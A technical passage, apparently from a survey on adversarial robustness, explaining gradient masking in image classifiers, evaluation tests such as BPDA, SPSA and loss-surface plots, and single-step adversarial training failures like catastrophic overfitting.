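This would be a guarantee if L were known exactly, but CLEVER estimates L by computing gradients at random points near the image and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values.

Goodfellow showed how this can fail. He took an ordinary, vulnerable network and put a staircase function in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

With c = 255, this only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network behaves almost as before. But the derivative is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER then estimates L as zero and rates the model as extremely robust.

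CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose slopes have a finite limit, so it does not cover a staircase, which has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. If the ramps are narrow enough, it is arbitrarily unlikely that any random sample falls on one. He also argued that because computers round all numbers, every non-constant function on a computer changes in jumps.

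The ramps must be extremely narrow for a large image, because a single pixel on a ramp produces a very steep gradient. With 200,000 sample points of 3,072 pixel values each, at least one pixel would probably land on a ramp if the ramps covered more than about a billionth of each stair. Standard 32-bit numbers cannot represent a ramp that narrow, so in practice the example turns back into a staircase. Goodfellow's argument about rounding on computers therefore matters more for actual use.

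Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They point out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and samples many points, which helps it escape small regions with masked gradients. For staircases and other non-differentiable operations, they add BPDA. They argue that CLEVER is meant for people with full access to the model, who know which operation to replace. They concede that finite differences would not work through a non-differentiable input operation.

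They tested the extension on a DenseNet-121 network and 100 ImageNet images. One version of the model reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another applied JPEG compression. The average estimated safe L2 distances were:

| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

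With BPDA, the transformations no longer produced spuriously high scores. Weng and colleagues conclude that they add no real robustness.

They also propose a second-order version for networks with smooth activation functions. It combines the gradient norm b at the image with an estimate a of the largest curvature nearby:

r = min((−b + √(b² + 2a · g(x₀))) / a, R)

On a small CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, its average estimate was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original version. The mean distance an attack needed was 0.264. This version does not by itself solve the problem in the staircase example, because a staircase has zero slope and zero curvature wherever a sample is likely to fall.

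BPDA corrects the CLEVER score for a known staircase function, but the result is no longer a bound for the real model. A tiny change can raise a pixel just below a threshold by a whole level, and the identity derivative does not account for that jump. The real model could therefore change its prediction within the distance that CLEVER reports as safe. Goodfellow's original objection, that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, also applies to the extended method.

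### Wrong gradients through diffusion purification

More recent defences, such as diffusion purification, raise these problems again on a larger scale. Diffusion purification adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic images), and passes the result to a classifier. The process is random. It can also run the network dozens of times, so storing everything needed to compute an exact gradient takes a lot of memory.

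Researchers therefore tested these defences with approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that researchers considered BPDA the strongest available white-box attack on most such defences. The evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known one, instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving an equation backwards and depends on the numerical solver's accuracy.

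*ADBM* (2024) describes the adjoint attack as flawed and criticizes two attempts to improve on it. The first approximated the purification process, so it did not compute the full gradient. The second computed the full gradient using checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate results during the backward pass, but it took too few attack steps or averaged over too few random draws. Averaging matters because the exact gradient of one random run is only a noisy estimate of the average gradient.

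Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each adversarial example only once. They also argue that gradient attacks in effect target the diffusion model rather than the classifier, so that the purifier itself produces adversarial images. According to *DiffBreak*, the defence collapses once the evaluation accounts for its randomness and for attackers who submit the same image repeatedly, who may need only one success. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, adds that versions which vote over several purifications also collapse.

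An independent test reproduced part of the result. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard purifiers under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. This attack limits the perceptual difference between images rather than the change to each pixel, so the figure is not comparable with results at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *TARO*'s own purifiers were substantially more robust to the same attack.

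Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that even correctly averaging gradients over all of a purifier's random runs can make the attack ineffective. For example, if a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half, the average is 0, although moving the pixel either way would raise the loss in half the runs. Their attack concentrates on the most vulnerable runs. This suits an attacker who can try repeatedly, whereas EOT suits one who needs the image to succeed on average.

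By November 2026, evaluations had become more careful. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies purifiers for the page images that AI agents act on, differentiates exactly through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. It also averages the loss over noise draws. The first attack was still not strong enough. Running it for longer and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points on a sample of 20 pages, and a second purifier's by 2.5.

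### A model with a mismatched backward pass

Some models contain their own approximate backward pass. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a second classifier to adversarially trained networks. The network's original last layer first assigns each image in a batch to a class. The new classifier averages the internal features of the images in each class, mixes these averages with ones stored from training, and gives each image the class of the nearest mixed average.

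The forward pass uses hard class assignments, while the backward pass uses softmax probabilities. BPDA makes the same substitution to attack a model, whereas Wang uses it to make the model trainable. Wang identifies two difficulties for an attacker: the backward pass poorly approximates the forward pass, and a tiny change to an image can switch its assigned class, which abruptly shifts the averages used in the next step.

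Wang acknowledges that an earlier version without the stored averages had seemed robust only because of this masking. For the final version, Wang ran PGD-type attacks on two substitutes, the original classifier and a version that used softmax probabilities in both passes, and tested the resulting images on the real model. Wang then ran Square Attack directly on the real model and reported the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks achieved.

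With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the new classifier raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% on the strongest base model and from 58.0% to 63.6% on the weakest. Wang tested the models with and without the new classifier on a quarter of the test images, using 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100.

The comparison still favours the new classifier, because the base models faced attacks that used their exact gradients, while the modified ones faced attacks on substitutes, whose adversarial examples might not transfer fully. Uesato and colleagues' denoiser shows how large this transfer gap can be, and Square Attack is usually weaker than a gradient attack on an adversarially trained model. Some of the gain of 2 to 6 points may therefore come from a weaker attack. Optimising the real model's loss with large-batch SPSA would be a more direct test, provided the perturbations were large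 enough to change the hard assignments.

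## Tests for gradient masking and what they can prove

Most tests for gradient masking compare two attacks, or one attack at two budgets, where the tester knows in advance which should do more damage. If that one does less, it has missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues add practical advice on each.

A result in the wrong order shows that a measured robust accuracy is too high, but not that masking is the reason, because a bug or a badly chosen step size can have the same effect. A result in the right order is even weaker evidence. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

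### Comparisons with a known order

Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks because they can correct a wrong direction. If FGSM does more damage than PGD, PGD has probably become stuck at a local optimum, or its steps were too small to reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker who knows the model's internals can ignore them and run the black-box attack. For the same reason, gradient-based attacks should beat transfer attacks and gradient-free ones such as SPSA and Square Attack. If a transfer or gradient-free attack succeeds on images where PGD failed, the target's gradient is the first thing to examine. Carlini and colleagues also recommend an attack that uses only the predicted label, because a model that thresholds its outputs can stop attacks that need confidence values.

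Random sampling should find no adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest sampling far from the image first and moving closer each time a sample succeeds, with a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. Even if 100,000 samples all fail, this shows only that adversarial examples probably make up less than 0.003% of the perturbations within the budget.

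Attack success should rise with the perturbation budget ε. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot increase with ε. When measured accuracy does increase, as it did for one of the ballot classifiers under cross-entropy, the attack with the larger budget has missed adversarial examples that lie within the smaller budget.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed 100% of the time. An L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a deterministic model gives only one label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, accuracy can therefore be at most 10%. With a budget of 1, as in the ballot experiments, accuracy should be 0% unless the model always predicts the same class. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε and extending the curve until it reaches 0%.

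They also recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million.

The tester should compare attacks image by image, because average success rates don't show whether the weaker attack breaks images that the stronger one misses. Suppose PGD breaks 500 of 1,000 images and SPSA breaks 450, including 100 that PGD missed. Together they break 600, so robust accuracy is at most 40%, rather than the 50% measured with PGD alone. It is normal for SPSA to break a few images that PGD misses, as in Uesato and colleagues' comparison of the two attacks.

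### Plotting the loss surface

A plot of the loss around an image can show why an attack stalls. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) plots the loss at x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ over a grid of values of a and b. The direction d₁ points towards an adversarial example, and d₂ is a random direction at right angles to it. A gradient attack can climb a smooth slope, but spikes can trap it and a plateau gives it no slope to follow.

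Gomes uses a simpler plot that needs no adversarial example. It shows the loss along the gradient direction for several images, and the average over those images. On an undefended network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high, and on a robust network it rose much less. Only on his FGSM-trained network did the loss rise sharply and then fall sharply.

These plots can mislead in several ways. Cross-entropy looks flat on a saturated model, so the tester should plot the margin loss as well. A coarse grid can make a stepped loss surface look smooth. A plot covers only one or two directions out of thousands, so a smooth plot doesn't rule out masking.

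### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

"Ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. Its combining rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from that class's scores. In the released code, each class's final score is the third highest of its adjusted scores.

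The defence seemed credible because it kept high accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training. An unbounded attack on it also produced images with recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on robust models often do. This suggested that its gradients could guide an attack.

Zhang and colleagues found that two existing tests would have revealed masking. One was a plot of the loss surface, which was full of spikes. When they fixed the model's random choices, the surface became much smoother, though it still had a significant local minimum. Averaging the loss over many random choices also made its overall shape more stable and left only small spikes. Much of the problem therefore came from randomness, and an attack can reduce its effect by averaging gradients.

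The second test, which Zimmermann and colleagues devised, checks the attack on a model known to be vulnerable. The tester replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The original attack then has to find these examples, and it did so only 60% of the time. This test doesn't require a second attack strong enough to expose the first one's failures.

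Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. They used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 test images, and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Adding transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
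| Adding averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Adding more steps, more averaging and a margin-type loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a version of the model that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then testing the resulting adversarial images on the real model. This worked better than attacking the real model directly, which is another standard sign of masking. The final accuracies were measured on only 100 images, so they have a sampling error of about 3 points, far less than the drops of about 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

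An earlier version of the evaluation ran the attack in several stages and mistakenly measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the total perturbation could be ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate script. They also point out that recognisable perturbations are not evidence of robustness, since an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced them and was only slightly robust.

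### SPSA against PGD on kernel machines

Plots and planted adversarial examples exposed the problem in the Ensemble evaluation. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of SPSA with PGD singled out one family of models.

A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples, as measured by a function called a kernel. A random feature classifier approximates this with many wave-like functions of the input, whose frequencies are drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the kernel. Very high frequencies are rare for the Gaussian kernel, but the Laplacian kernel has a heavy-tailed distribution, so some of its frequencies are extremely high.

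Yadav and colleagues attacked classifiers with 50,000 random features, using the Gaussian version on Fashion-MNIST and the Laplacian version on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| L∞ budget | Gaussian, PGD | Gaussian, SPSA | Laplacian, PGD | Laplacian, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.66 | 89.66 | 89.43 | 89.43 |
| 1/255 | 84.63 | 85.69 | 87.22 | 77.11 |
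| 4/255 | 63.72 | 69.58 | 85.84 | 56.25 |
| 8/255 | 42.91 | 49.19 | 84.62 | 30.12 |
| 20/255 | 6.85 | 15.96 | 81.08 | 8.55 |
| 55/255 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 59.37 | 8.04 |

At 8/255, PGD barely lowered the Laplacian classifier's accuracy, but SPSA caused it to misclassify most of the images. The two classifiers in the table used different datasets, but Yadav and colleagues also report masking in Laplacian random feature classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and on a third dataset, QMNIST. Comparing PGD accuracy across budgets would not have revealed the masking, because accuracy fell steadily as ε grew.

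Yadav and colleagues blame the very high frequencies, and a single wave shows why. The derivative of cos(kt) is −k sin(kt), which can be as large as k. SPSA instead compares the values at t + α and t − α and divides by 2α, which gives

−sin(kt) · sin(kα) / α

A wave of amplitude 1 contributes at most 1/α to the finite-difference estimate, however high its frequency. At a budget of 8/255, Yadav and colleagues used α = 0.001, so a wave with k = 1,000,000 can contribute up to 1,000,000 to the exact gradient but at most 1,000 to the estimate. The exact gradient is correct at the point itself, but the slope of such a wave reverses after a tiny step. The finite difference limits the wave's contribution, so slower waves have more influence on the direction of the attack.

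### Why a weak gradient-free attack proves little

SPSA was less effective than PGD on all the other models that Yadav and colleagues tested, so they conclude that those models do not mask their gradients. This conclusion depends on how strong SPSA was. For most models, they used only 16 random directions per step. For a 784-pixel image, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is then about 0.14.

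On Fashion-MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 20/255, PGD reduced a Gaussian support vector machine's accuracy to 8.29%, while SPSA reduced it only to 50.23%. SPSA therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 41.9% of the test images. If masking had weakened PGD so much that it left 45% accuracy, SPSA would still have looked weaker, and the model would still have passed the test.

In this case, PGD's own result is reassuring because it lowered accuracy to 8%, which can overstate robust accuracy by at most 8 points. The comparison matters more when PGD also fails on most images. On KMNIST with a budget of 8/255, a Laplacian support vector machine had 90.54% clean accuracy, 82.89% under PGD and 88.32% under SPSA. SPSA lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, so it can't show that PGD's result is accurate.

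Gomes's CIFAR-10 experiments include models that pass such a comparison, or nearly do, although their gradients are misleading. SPSA used 256 samples and 15 steps. Accuracy with an L∞ budget of 8/255, except in the unbounded column, was:

| Model | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Unbounded PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Gradient clipping during training | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
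| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

PGD beat FGSM on all four models, so they all passed that test. SPSA was much weaker than PGD on the model with gradient clipping, even though AutoAttack later fooled that model on every image. On Feature Scatter, SPSA beat PGD by only half a point, which a tester could easily dismiss as chance, while PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 28 points. Only Adversarial Interpolation looked suspicious under the unbounded attack. SPSA failed on many of the same images as PGD, so their agreement did not show that either result was accurate.

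Before relying on a gradient-free attack, the tester should therefore increase the number of queries until accuracy stops falling. The attack should also come close to PGD on a similar model with reliable gradients. Breaking an undefended network is too easy a check, since Gomes's SPSA attack reduced two such networks to 0% accuracy but left 41% on the model with gradient clipping. Carlini and colleagues note that the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 performed poorly on randomized models, so the comparison proves especially little for such models.

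### A random model that passes the tests

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to using Athalye and colleagues' five signs as a test. The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the amount during adversarial training. Its inventors reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues rely on that report and test whether the robustness is real.

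They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with PGD, using 10 steps and five restarts. In one version of the attack, every step averaged 25 gradients over the noise. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the results for noise in the weights, with one learned noise level per layer, were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 78.12% | 50.94% | No noise to average |
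| Adversarial training with noise injection | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Noise injection raised measured robust accuracy by almost 10 points under ordinary PGD, but under PGD with averaged gradients the model was more than 6 points less robust than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same pattern in all 16 combinations of architecture, budget and type of noise they tested.

The model can pass the tests because its gradients, though noisy, still point in a good direction on average. PGD therefore reduces accuracy more than FGSM does (to 60.60% rather than 71.24%), and a larger budget can still help the attack. The noise also disturbs black-box attacks that query the model. The five signs are good at detecting an attack that fails almost completely, but this attack was only about 16 points too weak.

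However, ten steps is a short attack. Averaging 25 gradients also takes 25 times as much computation, and a longer run of ordinary PGD can average out some of the noise from step to step. Doubling the number of steps, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, might therefore have revealed the problem. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks that average gradients to the tests, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

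### Measuring masking directly

Gomes objects that checklists give mostly yes-or-no answers and don't show how severe the masking is. He proposes continuous measures that take less computation than a strong attack. One is the average L2 norm of the input gradient. If a defence stops single-step attacks but has a large gradient, the loss probably curves sharply near the image, so the gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes over larger steps.

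Another measure is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. A high value means that the gradient at the clean image points roughly towards the high-loss point that PGD found. The value is very low for Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3 network with single-step training.

Both measures are better at detecting misleading gradients than missing ones. If a high gradient norm is the warning sign, a saturated model would pass because its norm is near zero. The cosine similarity is undefined if either perturbation is zero. PGD also follows the model's gradients, so its perturbation may be a poor reference when those gradients are wrong throughout the perturbation budget.

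Gomes also adds a test to the checklist, that reasonable single-step attacks should not do much worse than stronger attacks. This identifies the models with 0% accuracy under PGD but over 70% under FGSM, which pass the usual test because PGD beats FGSM. But one of his undefended networks also had 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. A large gap therefore shows that FGSM is a poor measure of robustness, but does not by itself show that a model masks its gradients.

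Judging any of these measures requires knowing which models mask their gradients. Gomes labelled the models using the checklist, his additional test and AutoAttack. A measure that agrees well with those labels could still miss masking that those tests miss.

### Passing three checks

Some defence papers still treat passing a few of these tests as evidence that masking is absent. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose A3, a module that rescales a network's activations using a learned mask. To show that A3 does not rely on obfuscated gradients, they check three properties based on Athalye and colleagues' guidelines. Their main results give reason for doubt. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was:

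| Attack | Without A3 | With A3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.96% | 62.43% | 5.47 points |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 points |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 points |

PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does on both models, as expected. But on the model with A3, accuracy is almost 10 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with about 3 points on the original model. Two-thirds of the accuracy gain measured with PGD disappears under AutoAttack. The module therefore makes PGD a less reliable test, regardless of the results of the three checks.

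The loss may be part of the reason. Carlini and Wagner's attack is weaker than PGD on the original model but almost 5 points stronger on the model with A3. A3 also lowers the model's average confidence in its correct predictions under PGD from 81% to 61%. Label smoothing, which also makes predictions less extreme, weakened cross-entropy attacks in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

The mask itself may hide part of the gradient. Gonçalves and colleagues chose a differentiable mask to avoid obfuscation. If u is the output of the learned projection and g₁ and g₂ are random draws, each mask value simplifies to

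m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + g₁ − g₂) / τ)), with τ = 0.1

The slope of m is 2.5 when u + g₁ − g₂ is 0, but only about 0.0005 when that sum is 1. The mask is differentiable everywhere but nearly flat over most of its range. The gradient can still reach the pixels through the activations that the mask rescales, so an attack would lose only part of its information and could still pass the usual tests.

An adaptive attack could use a larger τ on the backward pass only, as in BPDA. If the model still samples g₁ and g₂ at test time, the attack could also average gradients over them. The 3-point gain under AutoAttack may be real, but this attack would test it more directly than the three checks do.

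A stronger attack can also score worse than a weaker one for reasons other than gradient masking. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in binary pulses. Ten steps of PGD lowered its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by 92.0%, while 100 steps of Auto-PGD lowered it by only 89.4%. However, the attacks were minimising the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy. Auto-PGD was better at this, removing 89% of the detections while PGD removed only 29%.

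Kang and Baek give three reasons for ruling out obfuscated gradients. More PGD steps removed more detections, an attack on the neurons' internal state affected only this detector, and attacks did not transfer between models. The effect of more steps is relevant evidence, but failed transfer can simply mean the models differ.

### What to do after a failed test

| Test | Failing result | Innocent explanations | Next step |
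|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative against single-step | FGSM breaks images that PGD misses | PGD cannot reach the edge of the budget, or returns its last point instead of its best | Correct the step size and returned point, then plot the loss along the gradient |
| White-box against transfer | Examples from a substitute break images that the direct attack misses | The direct attack used fewer steps or a weaker loss | Match the settings, then remove parts of the defence one at a time to find the one that blocks the attack |
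| Gradient-based against gradient-free | SPSA or Square Attack breaks many images that PGD misses | The model is random and sometimes errs without an attack, or the losses differ | Classify the images again, then try a logit loss, BPDA or averaged gradients |
| Larger budget | Accuracy rises with ε | The steps grew with the budget and became too coarse | Use smaller and more numerous steps, and start from successes at smaller budgets |
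| No bound | Accuracy stays above 0% | The attack has too few steps to cross the pixel range, or the model always predicts one class | Add steps, then change the loss |
| Random sampling | Noise breaks images that PGD misses | The model is random, or PGD had no random start | Classify the images again and add restarts |
| More steps | Accuracy keeps falling | The attack has not converged, even though the gradient is sound | Keep doubling the steps until accuracy settles |
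| Averaged gradients | Accuracy falls when the attack averages over the model's randomness | The averaged attack used more computation | Give ordinary PGD the same number of gradients, and report the lower accuracy |
| Loss-surface plot | The plot shows spikes, a plateau or a sharp rise and fall | Cross-entropy has saturated, or the grid is too coarse | Plot the margin on a finer grid, with randomness fixed and then averaged |
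| Planted adversarial examples | The attack misses examples that exist by construction | The new last layer did not train correctly | Check the planted examples, then strengthen the attack before using it on the original model |

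## Training methods that produce masked gradients

Many models that fail these tests developed misleading gradients unintentionally during training, even though they contain no rounding step or other component that blocks gradients. Adversarial training can cause this if it uses a weak attack to make training examples, because the training loss falls whether the model becomes robust or the attack just stops working. Label smoothing, privacy-preserving training and some settings of TRADES can also mask gradients.

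### The degenerate minimum

Adversarial training tries to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget. Finding that perturbation is slow, so single-step training uses the FGSM example instead. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this shortcut allows two solutions. The model may be robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, or the loss may curve so sharply near each image that the gradient no longer leads to the harmful perturbations. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum.

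FGSM training measures the loss only after a full-budget step along the signed gradient. A loss that stays at 0.1 throughout the step therefore gives the same training loss as one that climbs to 5 halfway and returns to 0.1 at the end. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found signs of this pattern in a network that had lost its robustness during single-step training. PGD attacks on that network changed many pixels by less than the full budget, whereas attacks on a robust network changed most pixels by the full budget.

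Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with one trained on single-step adversarial examples. On average, a single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of the adversarial examples computed on itself and 36.3% of those computed on a different, undefended network. Examples computed on it fooled an ordinary Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The training had therefore weakened the attack itself, besides teaching the network to classify the attack's examples correctly.

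Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the training examples on other fixed, pre-trained networks, so training cannot weaken those examples by changing the model's own loss surface. With this method, a single step reached 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, depending on which networks supplied the examples. The highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The method improved the gradients, but white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step still succeeded about as often as before.

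### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training usually works at first. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in training but by very different amounts later. When the change is abrupt, accuracy under PGD falls to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

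Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse at about epoch 23 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. After the collapse, these gradients were almost perpendicular. Measured robustness doubled under FGSM, but PGD still fooled the model on every image, so the masking affected only the single-step attack.

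The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

### Why a random start only delays the collapse

Wong and colleagues found that starting the FGSM step at a random point in the budget could prevent the collapse. Their start covers the whole budget, unlike the one in R+FGSM. They tested each CIFAR-10 model using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, again with a budget of 8/255:

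| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

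One proposed explanation is that random starts help by varying the training examples, since FGSM from the clean image changes almost every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every pixel to change by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the extra variety was unnecessary.

They argue instead that a random start shortens the perturbation, because the random change and the gradient step partly cancel. If a is the step size divided by ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

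ε · √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

With a random start and a step of 10/255, the typical perturbation size is about 0.89ε, or 7/255. The gradient predicts changes in the loss more accurately over shorter distances, so FGSM from the clean image with a step of 7/255 should work about as well as the random start. With early stopping, it gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step of 8/255.

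However, perturbation length can't fully explain the collapse. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), N-FGSM addresses the collapse by strengthening the perturbation and removing the projection, which makes perturbations longer.

A random start can delay the collapse of single-step training without preventing it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest perturbation budget at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it postponed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the delay to random starts sometimes finding harmful examples again after a collapse has begun, which lets the model recover. In its experiments, training with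 random starts still failed after about 15,000 batches, while training without them recovered from several collapses by switching to PGD for a few batches each time.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Differentiating the penalty requires a second backward pass through the gradient calculation, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

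### ZeroGrad and MultiGrad

Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (*ZeroGrad*, 2021) attribute the problem to the smallest components of the input gradient. Because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, a slight change in the model's weights can flip the sign of a tiny component and move that pixel to the opposite end of the perturbation budget. The training example then changes greatly even though the gradient has hardly changed, and they argue that this leads to a huge weight update.

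Their two methods remove such components during training:

- **ZeroGrad** starts at a random point and sets the smallest components of each image's gradient to zero before taking signs. On CIFAR-10 it removes the lowest 35% by absolute value.
- **MultiGrad** computes the gradient at several random points, usually three, and changes only the pixels whose sign is the same at all of them.

In experiments with ordinary single-step training, the weights changed sharply in the same epoch as the collapse. Removing the lowest 35% of components prevented the accompanying jump in the perturbations. This fits the proposed explanation, but the timing alone does not show whether the large update caused the collapse or resulted from it.

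Removing the smallest gradient components weakens the training attack only a little. To a first approximation, it reduces the loss increase by ε times the sum of their absolute values. If the components' absolute values are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, the smallest 35% account for 12% of the total. In training, the gain in stability can justify using a slightly weaker example.

There is no reason to zero small gradients, as ZeroGrad does, when attacking a finished model. The weights no longer change, so the instability that ZeroGrad prevents can't arise, and the attack may need the lost 12% to cross the decision boundary. A fixed threshold could also erase a saturated model's small but correct gradient, a problem ZeroGrad avoids by setting its threshold separately for each image.

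Golgooni and colleagues trained models with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy under 50-step PGD, in per cent, and training time were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.10 | 0.00 | 38.73 | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55 | 25.08 | 39.42 | 22.6 |
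| MultiGrad | 47.85 | 25.31 | 43.66 | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 47.58 | 24.52 | 42.08 | 87.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43 | 26.72 | 47.28 | 33.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04 | 26.79 | 52.08 | 124.2 |

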